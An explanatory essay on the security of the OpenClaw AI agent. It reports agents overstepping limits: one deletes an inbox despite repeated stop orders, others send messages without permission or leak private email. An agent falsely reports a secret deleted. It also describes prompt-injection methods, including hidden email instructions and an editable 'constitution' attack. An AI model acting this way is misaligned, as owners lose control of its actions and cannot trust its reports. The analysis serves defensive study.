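An exposed instance is a running copy of the software that anyone can reach from the public internet. Researchers find them by sending requests to huge numbers of internet addresses and noting which replies look like OpenClaw's. Published counts range from about 28,000 to about 500,000. Much of the gap exists because researchers counted different things at different times.

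SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security, reported in February 2026 that it had found about 28,000 internet addresses with an exposed OpenClaw control panel. It put the number of instances at about 40,000, because one address can serve several. That estimate roughly agrees with the count of about 42,000 instances that the security researcher Maor Dayan made around the same time.

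Later and larger figures are harder to trace. One is about 245,000 exposed copies. Datawhale, a Chinese group that publishes free courses, reports more than 270,000 for early 2026, all without authentication, and credits unnamed "security researchers". The figure of 500,000 may count all running copies, not just exposed ones. In one version that circulated among programmers, 135,000 of the 500,000, or about a quarter, were open to the internet.

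Some of the growth is surely real, because the software was spreading fast. But a running total also grows faster than a count taken on one day. Home internet addresses change, so a scanner can count the same machine twice. Scans also include decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

An attacker may also be unable to use an exposed copy. The scanner has found something that responds, but the response may be a request for a password or token. To get further, an attacker needs a copy with no authentication, a stolen token or an unpatched flaw. Dayan tested for this and confirmed that about 5,000 of his 42,000 instances were vulnerable. The true number may have been higher, since he could confirm only what he tested for. Even a vulnerable copy may be on a rented server with nothing valuable on it.

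On the other hand, a copy can be at risk without being exposed to the internet. An email with hidden instructions reaches an agent on a private network just as easily, and the flaw CVE-2026-25253 let an attacker in through the victim's own browser. So a count of exposed instances is a poor estimate of how many users were at risk, and it could be too high or too low.

The number of exposed copies found by a scan is an even less reliable count of people who ignored the warnings. On an ordinary computer, somebody has to change a setting to expose the gateway, and the warning in the wizard advises beginners not to do this alone. But the versions packaged for containers such as Docker's are open by default, as the developers now state in their guide, so their users could be exposed without having changed anything. A scan also doesn't show who owns each copy. Some exposed copies will belong to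 beginners, and others to people who know how to rent a server but carelessly leave it open.

### Research on whether people heed warnings

Researchers have studied security warnings most closely in web browsers, where users heed them more often than is commonly believed. In *You've Been Warned*, published in 2008, Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong sent 60 people in a laboratory simulated phishing emails, which imitate a real company to steal passwords. Of the 60, 97% fell for at least one. Some participants then saw an active warning, which interrupts users until they make a choice, and 79% of them heeded it. Only one person heeded a passive warning, which appears without blocking anything.

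OpenClaw's wizard shows an active warning. The security guide and Shadow's remark on Discord are passive, and if people respond to them as they did to the passive browser warning, these warnings have kept very few people away.

People may behave unusually well or badly in a laboratory, so Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied real browsing. Their 2013 paper, *Alice in Warningland*, used data that Chrome and Firefox collected from users, covering more than 25 million warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings in Firefox and about a quarter in Chrome. They clicked through a third of warnings that a site's encrypted connection could not be trusted in Firefox, and 70% in Chrome.

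The gap between the two browsers suggests that design matters a lot. Felt and other colleagues later redesigned Chrome's warning about encrypted connections to make the safe choice the prominent one. *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) reports that nearly 30% more of all users then turned back, but that the new text failed to make people understand the threat. If the aim is to turn people back, OpenClaw's developers were right to make "no" the preselected answer. The result is a problem for the consent argument, however, because a warning can change what people do without informing them.

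A warning on an installation screen is probably weaker than a browser warning. Someone who turns back at a browser warning usually loses little, because the page is one of many they could visit. Someone who sees OpenClaw's warning has already heard about the software, decided to get it and run the installer, so turning back means abandoning that plan. A browser warning also appears only when there is reason to suspect a particular site, while OpenClaw shows every user the same text, and people are used to dismissing text that everyone gets.

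*Trained to Accept?*, a 2010 paper by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, reports a field experiment closer to this situation. They showed different versions of a consent screen to 80,000 users of a privacy tool. The more the screen resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. OpenClaw's warning is blunter than a licence agreement, but it appears at the same point, where people have had years of practice at saying yes.

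These studies also measure a different kind of success, because a browser warning works if everybody turns back, while OpenClaw's is supposed to turn back beginners and let experts through. An overall click-through rate can't show whether it does. In Akhawe and Felt's data, users of Linux, which is popular with programmers, clicked through phishing warnings considerably more often than Windows users in both browsers. They may have been curious, or confident that they could look at a phishing page without harm. If people click through because they are confident, OpenClaw's warning will stop cautious beginners and let through overconfident ones along with the experts.

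The developers could learn more by asking a sample of new users whether they are experienced and recording who answers no. This would still miss people who never saw the question because a paid installer or another company's setup program had answered it for them.

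## Can advanced users keep themselves safe?

Developers who release early assume that users who follow the instructions can keep the risk small. Many people who installed OpenClaw were not experts, but the assumption may hold for those who were. To stay safe, experts have to configure the software, supervise the agent while it works, and recover when something goes wrong. Being good at one of these doesn't make someone good at the others. For example, a system administrator who can lock down a server may still approve every command the agent proposes without reading it.

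### What users report

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) studied public discussion of OpenClaw's security. The researchers, from York University in Toronto, collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, dated between January and July 2026. They had two language models search the posts for security concerns and told the models to include doubtful cases. The researchers then read the 1,218 posts that both models flagged and kept 162. They also took 358 issues labelled as security-related from OpenClaw's GitHub repository and kept the 180 that described a concrete problem.

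They then matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of types of software flaw. A report that described several flaws received several labels. This produced 521 labels of 59 types, which the researchers sorted into eight groups:

| Group | Labels | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | An open gateway, weak authentication, or an agent acting beyond its permissions |
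| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Keys, chats or files leaking through replies, logs or dashboards |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Untrusted text influencing the model or its tools |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | A skill or plugin running unsafe code |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Poorly protected passwords and keys |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Services that outsiders can reach |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Loops that waste money or computing power |
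| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

Some of these are configuration failures. One user complained that OpenClaw kept logins and keys in "basic text files". Other failures are of supervision. One user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for, in six hours. Another user connected the agent to Discord and Telegram, and reported that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

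Akhond and colleagues regard the problems with secrets, networks, resources and monitoring as ordinary lapses with well-known remedies. These groups make up only about 18% of the labels. They consider access, injection and execution problems harder, because these come from the way an agent turns text into actions. Skill probably helps with a good deal more than 18%, though, because the access group also includes gateways left open and weak passwords, which a competent administrator can fix in minutes.

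The counts don't show how often users come to harm. People who have had no problems have little reason to post about security, and people whose keys were stolen may not know it. Companies usually handle security incidents in private. A label also means only that a report contains evidence of a weakness, and some reports describe only possible harm. For example, the post that gave the paper its title warns that a malicious email "could" steal data.

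The models may also have missed relevant posts. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none that were relevant, but the miss rate could still be around 1.5%. Across the roughly 24,000 discarded posts, that would mean more than 300 missed posts, about twice as many as they kept. They call their counts lower bounds. They also did not measure how skilled the posters were, so the study can't show whether experts have fewer problems than beginners.

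The 162 Reddit posts and their 1,787 comments show which problems occur and which remedies users know. The researchers extracted 543 suggested protections from the comments and sorted them into seven groups. Limiting what the agent may access accounted for 27%, isolating it from the rest of the computer for 17%, monitoring and logging for 14%, and caution with skills and plugins for 12%. Protecting credentials, requiring human approval and restricting network access made up about 10% each. One commenter wrote, "Never run this on bare metal," meaning directly on a computer without a container or virtual machine.

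Akhond and colleagues conclude from this repeated advice that users are making up for protections the software lacks, and that developers should build them in and turn them on by default. Steinberger could reply that the same comments show experienced users already know what to do. But the study doesn't record who followed the advice or whether it worked. One user wrote, "I ask it for confirmation before it makes any changes", but the best-known accident with OpenClaw happened to someone who had given it almost exactly that instruction.

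### One expert's deleted email

The deleted inbox that Ying and colleagues wrote about belonged to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose field is making AI systems do what people intend. She described the accident on X on 23 February 2026.

The Meta executive came to trust OpenClaw after it had successfully managed a small test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it her real inbox. In the post that Willison quoted, she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". But the real inbox was so big that the software compressed the context, which removed her instruction.

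Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The commands continued, and a note in one of them read, "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent replied, "I violated it. You're right to be upset," and promised that it wouldn't happen again. The promise offered little protection, because it was text in a conversation, like the instruction that had disappeared.

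Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Within days, speakers were discussing it on the main stage of Mobile World Congress in Barcelona (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, argued there that if someone in charge of AI safety at Meta has problems with OpenClaw, everyone should ask how well developers test and harden such systems.

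Yue's case is less conclusive than her job title makes it sound. People don't learn the controls of a particular program by doing alignment research. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop" message, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. If they were right, one word might have worked where her longer messages failed. A single accident also can't show how often experts have them.

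The case is more useful as evidence about which safeguards work. Yue's safeguard was an instruction to the model, and OpenClaw's developers write in their security guide that even the standing instructions in a model's prompt are "soft guidance only". For hard enforcement, they point users to controls in the software, including approvals. With approvals on, the harness holds each command until the owner answers, even if the model has lost earlier instructions. But approvals are off by default, a setting the developers call "YOLO mode" in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*.

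Yue's weeks of testing also misled her. Her test inbox was too small to fill the context, so the fault that mattered could not appear. Expert users often learn to trust a tool by trying it on something unimportant first. This is usually sensible, but it works only if the trial resembles the real job.

### Do people read what they approve?

Approvals protect only users who pay attention to them. The best data on whether people do comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for most of its history asked for approval by default before running commands. Its users mostly do software work, so they are closer than the general public to the experts Steinberger had in mind.

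Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users.

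The researchers see this as a change of method, in which users go from checking every step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong as they gain experience. The change could well reflect skill. Someone who has watched an agent for hundreds of hours knows which tasks it handles reliably, and reading every command in a long task is a poor use of attention if the mistake is in the plan.

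Complacency would produce the same rise in automatic approval, because a user who has seen thousands of harmless commands may stop expecting a harmful one. The rise in interruptions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since most interruptions are not about danger and don't require the user to think about security. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

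Anthropic's researchers offer other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Newcomers may approve each step only because the default settings require it, until they find the setting they wanted all along. People who had a bad accident early on may also have given up, which would mean that the users who reached 750 sessions were partly the lucky ones.

Anthropic commissioned a direct test of whether people refuse dangerous commands, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a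 session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's engineers call this decline approval fatigue, meaning that people who keep clicking "approve" gradually stop paying attention. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

The test probably understates how well human review works. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and they might have looked harder at a command that could delete their own files. Anthropic was also promoting an alternative called auto mode, in which a second AI system reviews each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if real owners caught three times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

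Data from real use is also discouraging. Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission requests. That alone proves little, because most commands are harmless, but a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. When the agent presented a plan for approval instead of a single command, users rejected 39% of the plans. People seem to be much better at judging a plan than a long series of commands, which suggests that an expert supervising an agent should ask for plans and require approval only for the individual actions that matter most.

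### Recovering from a mistake

Expertise has a clearer benefit once something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using Claude to rate how well each user understood the task. Among sessions that hit trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still ended in verified success, such as passing tests. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. When partial success also counted, users of intermediate skill did about as well as experts.

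This is only indirect evidence about safety. The ratings measured knowledge of the subject, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert on an accounting script. Claude based the ratings partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert. Most importantly, the theft of a password can't be undone, whereas a programmer can usually undo a mistake in code by going back to an earlier version.

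OpenClaw's developers tell users what to do after an accident: stop the gateway, close any outside access, replace every key that may have leaked, and read the logs to find out what happened. An expert can do this much faster than a beginner, who may not know which keys the agent had. Yue completed the first step when she killed the processes. Her agent was moving messages to the trash rather than erasing them, so she may have been able to recover some. If it had been sending them to a stranger, stopping it would have protected only the messages it had not yet sent.

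### A careful setup

Suppose an experienced user wants OpenClaw to help with her email and calendar, and follows the developers' advice closely.

She starts by installing the agent on a separate computer, or at least a virtual machine, under its own user account. She gives it a fresh browser profile and doesn't sign in there to her personal Apple or Google account or her password manager. A bad command can then destroy only what is on that machine, and the agent can't use her existing website logins. But she has another machine to maintain, and she has to copy over any documents on her laptop that she wants the agent to work on. Isolation also doesn't protect her email, which is on a server elsewhere, so Yue could still have lost messages even if she had isolated her Mac mini perfectly.

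Limiting the agent's credentials makes email safer. Our user could forward selected messages to the agent's own account, or give it a token that can read her mail but not change it. The mail server will then reject any request from the agent to delete her mail, regardless of what the model has read or forgotten. A separate phone number for the agent likewise keeps it out of her private chats. But with limited email access, the agent can only recommend what to delete, and she has to delete it herself. A commenter in the York study described the same tradeoff for programmers, who can give the agent a GitHub token that only lets it propose changes for a person to accept.

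Next she decides who may give the agent orders. An allowlist makes it ignore everyone except the people she names, and running the gateway on the local machine, behind a long random token, keeps out strangers on the internet. The developers write that most failures are simply cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", so this easy step may prevent a lot of trouble. But she gives up the convenience of letting her family or colleagues use the agent, and she still isn't protected from instructions hidden in an email.

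For this reason, she also restricts the tools. OpenClaw's developers publish a "hardened baseline" configuration that takes about a minute to install and leaves the agent with messaging but no shell commands, file access or scheduled jobs. Even a successful prompt injection can then do little. This step also takes away the most usefulness, because an agent set up like this could not have installed the software that transcribed Béchard's voice memos. The developers add that an agent with messaging can, by default, send to other conversations and other chat services. She has to restrict this separately to prevent a planted instruction from making the agent forward her mail.

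She will probably want some tools back, and she can restore them with approvals. She can pre-approve a few harmless commands and have the software request her approval for the rest. This prevents surprises like Yue's as long as she reads the requests, but the agent has to wait whenever she is asleep or busy. She also has to choose the pre-approved commands carefully. If they include Python, a general programming language, the agent can do almost anything by writing a short script, unless she turns on a stricter setting that requires approval for such scripts too. OpenClaw's developers describe approvals as guardrails and recommend sandboxing for a strong boundary.

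The sandbox limits the damage from commands she approves by mistake. She can also have a separate agent with no tools read incoming mail and pass only a summary to the main agent. Both measures add work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. Finally, after every change she runs OpenClaw's built-in security audit, which warns her if she has accidentally left something open.

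Defenders of early release can fairly say that a user who does all this substantially reduces her risk, although none of these studies measures by how much. She can't lose files that the agent can't reach or mail that it can't delete, even when she isn't paying attention. The risks that no configuration removes are much smaller than those of a standard installation on her main computer. Knowing how to configure the agent is therefore worth more than knowing how to supervise it, because she can get the settings right once, while supervising requires her to notice every dangerous command.

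Keeping the setup strict is difficult. The developers advise users to start with the least access that works and "widen it as you gain confidence". Yue did nearly this, but her confidence came from a test that hadn't revealed the problem. Claude Code's users have also loosened their controls over time. By June 2026, about half of active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking for approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

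Experts loosen the controls because access makes the agent useful. OpenClaw's website opened with the promise, "Clears your inbox, sends emails, manages your calendar, checks you in for flights." With read-only access and the hardened baseline, the agent in this example can't do any of these. It can give its owner a list each morning of the emails that need an answer, and she has to decide whether that is enough.

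## Can an agent be made secure before it is released?

Critics who want a developer to hold back an agent until it is secure rarely define "secure". It could mean that the code has no serious bugs, that the default settings are safe, or that an attacker can't trick the model. Developers know how to look for bugs, and they can change a default in minutes, but nobody knows how to build a model that can't be tricked. So whether it is reasonable to ask a developer to wait depends on which of these the critic means.

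### Bugs, defaults and prompt injection

A bug makes software do something its developers did not intend. CVE-2026-25253, which let a malicious link steal a user's token, was a bug, and a patch fixed it. A developer can pay auditors to look for bugs before release. The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw in 2026 and confirmed 24 flaws, none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). But an audit covers only the code the auditors read, and OpenClaw's developers published a new release about every two days for much of that year.

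An unsafe default, such as running commands without approval, exposes the user even though the software is working as its developers intended. OpenClaw's developers could change that default without new research, but the change would annoy many of their users.

Prompt injection has no comparable fix. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug", because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text.

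Organisations that would benefit greatly from a fix are no more hopeful. OpenAI, which sells agents, wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, would probably never be fully solved. The same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned programmers not to treat it like SQL injection, an older attack on databases that has a dependable fix. The centre thought prompt injection might never be fully preventable, and advised designers to limit what a manipulated model can do. OpenClaw's developers likewise write in their security roadmap, "We are not going to promise risk-free agents", and tell users to "assume the model can be manipulated".

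### The lethal trifecta

Even if the model can always be fooled, a developer can limit the consequences by restricting the agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content or its ability to send data out. Willison calls the combination of these three the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose a woman is planning a surprise party and keeps the time and place in a note on her computer. Her agent can read her notes, read her email and send email. A stranger emails her a recipe and hides an instruction below it, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to find notes about parties and email them to the sender. She asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail. The model reads the hidden instruction along with the recipe and may follow it, calling the tool that opens notes and then the one that sends email. If it does, the harness allows both calls because she uses both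 tools every day, and the stranger learns when and where the party is.

She could have prevented this leak by removing any one of the three elements:

- **Private data.** If the note is on a machine the agent can't reach, the model may still obey the stranger, but it has nothing to send.
- **Untrusted content.** If the agent sees only text that she wrote herself, the hidden line never reaches the model.
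- **A way out.** If the agent can read email but can't send anything, the party details may turn up in her summary, but only she will see them.

None of these measures makes the model harder to fool. They work because the harness enforces them, whatever the model returns.

Blocking every way an agent can send data out is harder than it looks. An agent that can't send email may still be able to open web pages, and it can leak the note by adding its text to the end of a web address that the stranger controls. The elements also don't have to be present in the same conversation. If the agent saves the stranger's instruction to memory on Monday, it may follow it on Thursday, when it has the notes open for another reason.

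The trifecta also covers only theft. An agent with no way to send data out could still delete the note. Shapira and colleagues point to Meta's broader Rule of Two, which treats changing things as seriously as sending data out. Under that rule, an unsupervised agent should be able to do at most two of the following: read untrusted input, reach sensitive data or systems, and change or send something. An assistant that clears its owner's inbox unsupervised would break the rule, because it does all three.

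### How often attacks succeed

Some agents resist prompt injection much better than others. *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) includes a benchmark of attacks through five kinds of text that shape an agent's behaviour: its standing instructions, memory, user profile, personality file and skills, with 30 test cases for each. On each of the paper's two measures, "inject" and "trigger", more than 60% of attacks on OpenClaw succeeded on average.

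NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw in a protective runtime, did only moderately better, at 56.2% and 50.9%. Claude Code had a much lower rate, though still above 20%, and significantly less functionality than harnesses such as OpenClaw.

These rates apply to a practised attacker who has already found a way to plant text, because the researchers took the test cases from attacks that their own automated system had collected. They don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to be attacked successfully. But even a 20% success rate is high if the attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance, the probability that at least one of ten emails would succeed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one trick will often resist similar ones, but an attacker can keep changing the trick.

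*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) suggests one reason why models miss attacks. It reports more than 1,200 rounds of attack on OpenClaw and five products derived from it. The agents often treated requests to scan a network, list folders or check which programs were running as ordinary troubleshooting. Administrators routinely take each of these steps, so a model that judges one command at a time has little reason to refuse.

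### Limiting the damage

The simplest defence is to label untrusted text. OpenClaw's harness wraps material from web pages and emails in markers that identify it as external. It also removes special character sequences that some self-hosted models would treat as the start of a new speaker's turn. An attacker could use these sequences to make an email look like an order from the owner. Labelling is worth doing, but it works only if the model doesn't follow instructions in the labelled text.

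CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design that Willison found promising, separates instructions from data much more strictly. One model receives only the owner's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and fills in values the program needs, such as a date. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each value against a set of rules before any tool acts on it.

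In the party example, the request to summarise the mail would produce a program that fetches the messages, summarises them and shows her the result. The program has no step that opens notes or sends email, and the hidden line can't add one, so the stranger could at most corrupt the summary.

In the 2025 version of its paper, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security on AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. This small loss is an average over tasks whose steps an agent can mostly plan in advance. Someone who tells a personal assistant to "do whatever my landlord's email asks" wants the untrusted text to determine the steps, which CaMeL is built to prevent. Someone also has to write the security rules and keep them up to date.

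OpenClaw's developers have added less ambitious controls around the model. An agent can change only a few of its own settings, and it can't use the settings tool to turn off approval for its commands. To limit outbound connections, they built Proxyline, which sends the software's network traffic through a filter that the owner controls. They acknowledge in the roadmap that some traffic can bypass it, including traffic from other programs that the agent starts.

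Requiring human approval also fails to stop some attacks. Wang and colleagues describe an experimental approval layer for OpenClaw that blocked more attacks than the software did alone. The layer recognised dangerous commands by their patterns, so it missed some encoded commands and some attempts to escape the sandbox.

OpenAI, which runs persistent agents of this kind internally, combines several such measures: a sandbox, automatic review of actions, a separate identity for each agent, and monitoring. A company with engineers to maintain them all can accept that the model will sometimes be fooled. Someone who installs OpenClaw on a laptop gets only the measures the developers turned on.

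### Agents of Chaos

Benchmarks use prepared attacks. Shapira and colleagues, in a study led from Northeastern University, wanted to see what attacks people would come up with, so they invited twenty AI researchers to interact with six live OpenClaw agents for two weeks and try to break them.

Each agent ran on its own rented virtual machine and had an email account and access to a Discord server. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions.

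In the first case, Natalie Shapira gave an agent named Ash a made-up password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, Ash offered to reset its whole email setup, and she confirmed twice. The reset cut Ash off from its mail, and its owner had to reinstall the software by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

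Other agents gave away private information. One refused to tell a stranger the Social Security number contained in an email. When the stranger asked for the full email instead, the agent sent it, including the number, bank details and medical information. Another researcher invented an urgent deadline, and Ash gave him a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

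One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the impersonation in the channel where they had been talking, because the account's permanent ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as genuine. Ash followed the researcher's orders to delete the files that held its memory and instructions and to reassign administrative access.

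In the most elaborate attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it sent the link to another agent without being asked.

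Some of the damage was minor. Two agents that a researcher had told to reply to each other did so for at least nine days, but used only about 60,000 tokens. Ash's handling of a request to monitor a file is more worrying for an owner. It started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete.

The agents withstood many of the textbook attacks. They refused to follow instructions hidden in an image or in encoded text, to obey more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands, or to forge an email's sender. The attacks that worked looked more like ordinary requests from someone who was upset, in a hurry or helping with a project. A developer who tested only for obvious injections could therefore judge an agent safe even though it would hand over its owner's email to anyone who asked politely.

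The study can't show how often agents fail, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples and didn't record every unsuccessful attack. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The study also doesn't show that one model is safer. Most of the worst cases involved agents running Kimi, but the researchers didn't systematically try the same attacks on both models.

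### What survives Steinberger's objection

Steinberger objects that the paper presented a setup with disabled guardrails as normal, and that OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent. He notes that the paper has since added a short acknowledgement about the guardrails. The February version's description of the setup already stated that the agents had unrestricted shell access and no limits on their tools. But its abstract refers to "realistic deployment settings", so his complaint about the framing has some basis.

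The configuration explains less than he suggests. He complains that there was no sandbox, but each agent had its own virtual machine, which isolated it more than a standard installation on a laptop would. Some agents had administrator rights that a standard installation might not give them, but an agent doesn't need those rights to forward an email, obey an edited document or delete its own memory files.

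His point about one trusted person is much stronger. OpenClaw's default pairing check would have shut out the impostor and most of the people who talked agents into revealing email. These cases are therefore weak evidence against giving a personal agent to one careful person, though they are good evidence against letting many strangers talk to it, which OpenClaw's developers also advise against.

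Even an agent that only one person can message may read text written by other people. The constitution attack began with a conversation that a careful owner would have blocked, but it worked through a document that someone else could edit, and many people ask an assistant to follow a shared document. Some of the failures need no attacker. An agent can falsely report that it has deleted something its owner asked it to delete, and a simple request can leave a program running indefinitely.

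Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering could fix from those that may need a new design. Impersonation on Discord is largely fixable, because the harness can check the account's permanent ID before the model sees the message. They doubt that engineering around the model will be enough to fix prompt injection, and warn that more capable agents could widen the gap between what an agent can do and what it can do safely.

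### The defaults in version 2.0

With version 2.0, six months after the study, OpenClaw's developers could change what a new user gets. The release notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, describe many new controls. Each session can now run in one of four modes, from read-only to full access, and only an administrator can choose full access. An approval applies only to the exact command, session and person it was given for. If the command runs a script, the software checks that the script hasn't changed since the owner reviewed it.

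But existing sessions with no mode keep their old settings, so upgrading doesn't tighten them. The sandbox also stayed off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a Register article.

Version 2.0 can also pass a password or key to a supported service without showing it to the model, which is an improvement because a model can't repeat a key it has never seen. However, according to ClawBeat, the software stores these secrets unencrypted on disk, so anyone who copies the disk or a backup can read them. An unsandboxed agent that can run any command might be able to read them too. Encryption would help more against a stolen laptop than against a hijacked agent, because the software has to be able to decrypt the keys to use them.

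The new shared sessions, in which several people work with one agent, do not fit well with Steinberger's reply to *Agents of Chaos*. The developers write that the new roles limit what people can do within one trusted installation but do not isolate hostile users from each other, which is consistent with their older advice that everyone on a gateway must trust everyone else. But a feature for inviting colleagues into a session makes it more likely that someone will share an agent with people who shouldn't have its access, and "one trusted person per agent" no longer describes how the product is meant to be used.

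Sandboxing still appears to be off by default in later versions. When a tester ran version 2026.9.3, OpenClaw's own security audit gave him a critical warning that sandboxing was off while web access was on, according to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026). The agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder. He used a very small local model, which OpenClaw's developers advise against for agents with tools, but without a sandbox a better model could have reached those files too. His test didn't establish whether the developers have since encrypted the stored secrets.

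### What a developer could establish first

A developer can do a good deal to secure an agent before release without solving prompt injection. The easiest step is to write down whom the agent trusts and which attacks it should withstand. The developer can also have outsiders audit the core code, although the audit will need repeating.

The developer can then test the harness as if the model had already been fooled. One way is to replace the model with a simple program that always requests the most harmful action available, such as deleting every file or sending every key to a stranger. Whatever the harness lets through is the worst that an injection could do under those settings. The test has a clear result, and the developer can repeat it for each release. OpenClaw would fail it badly with the standard installation and do far better with the hardened baseline.

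Attack rates like those in *AutoRedClaw* are worth publishing too, provided the developer names the model and the settings. Trials are also worth publishing if they use realistic amounts of data, which Summer Yue's small test inbox did not contain.

The developer could then release the agent with at least one element of the trifecta switched off. Users who want all three could turn on the rest after reading what that exposes. Many would do so immediately, and this warning would have the same weaknesses as any other. But choosing between an agent that drafts email and one that sends it is a much more specific decision than agreeing that the software is "inherently risky".

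Other standards would rule out release altogether. No developer can show that a large program has no bugs left, that an agent will stay safe however its owner configures it, or that it is immune to prompt injection. The hardest product to secure is the one that made OpenClaw popular, an assistant that reads everything, can do anything and doesn't stop to ask. Requiring it to be secure before release means, for now, that nobody may release it. A critic can defend that requirement, but should admit that it bans the design and that delaying the release won't satisfy it.

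## Does public review make an agent safer faster than it helps attackers?

A developer who can't secure an agent alone can publish the code and hope others will find the flaws. Steinberger says this is how OpenClaw got safer so quickly. But attackers can read public code too, so his argument works only if openness helps the people fixing the software more than those attacking it.

### Many eyes

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the optimistic view its slogan, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He reached this conclusion in *Release Early, Release Often*, where he tried to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers wrote over the internet, had so few bugs. He named it Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Torvalds treated his users as fellow developers and, in the early 1990s, sometimes released a new version more than once a day.

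Raymond reasoned that people approach a program with different habits and tools, so a bug that baffles its author may be obvious to somebody else. He also thought volunteers tend to be competent because they select themselves. Someone who has used the software, learned how it works and written a plausible fix probably has something to contribute.

Jamieson O'Reilly, who showed how much an outsider could read from a carelessly exposed OpenClaw installation, now leads the project's security programme, according to OpenClaw.

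But Raymond was writing about bugs in general, and most bugs are no use to attackers. If a program prints a page badly, nobody profits from finding the cause before the developers do. When the bug is a security flaw, some of the people looking for it are attackers.

### Anderson's model

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argued mathematically that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions. He made this argument in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* and later in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

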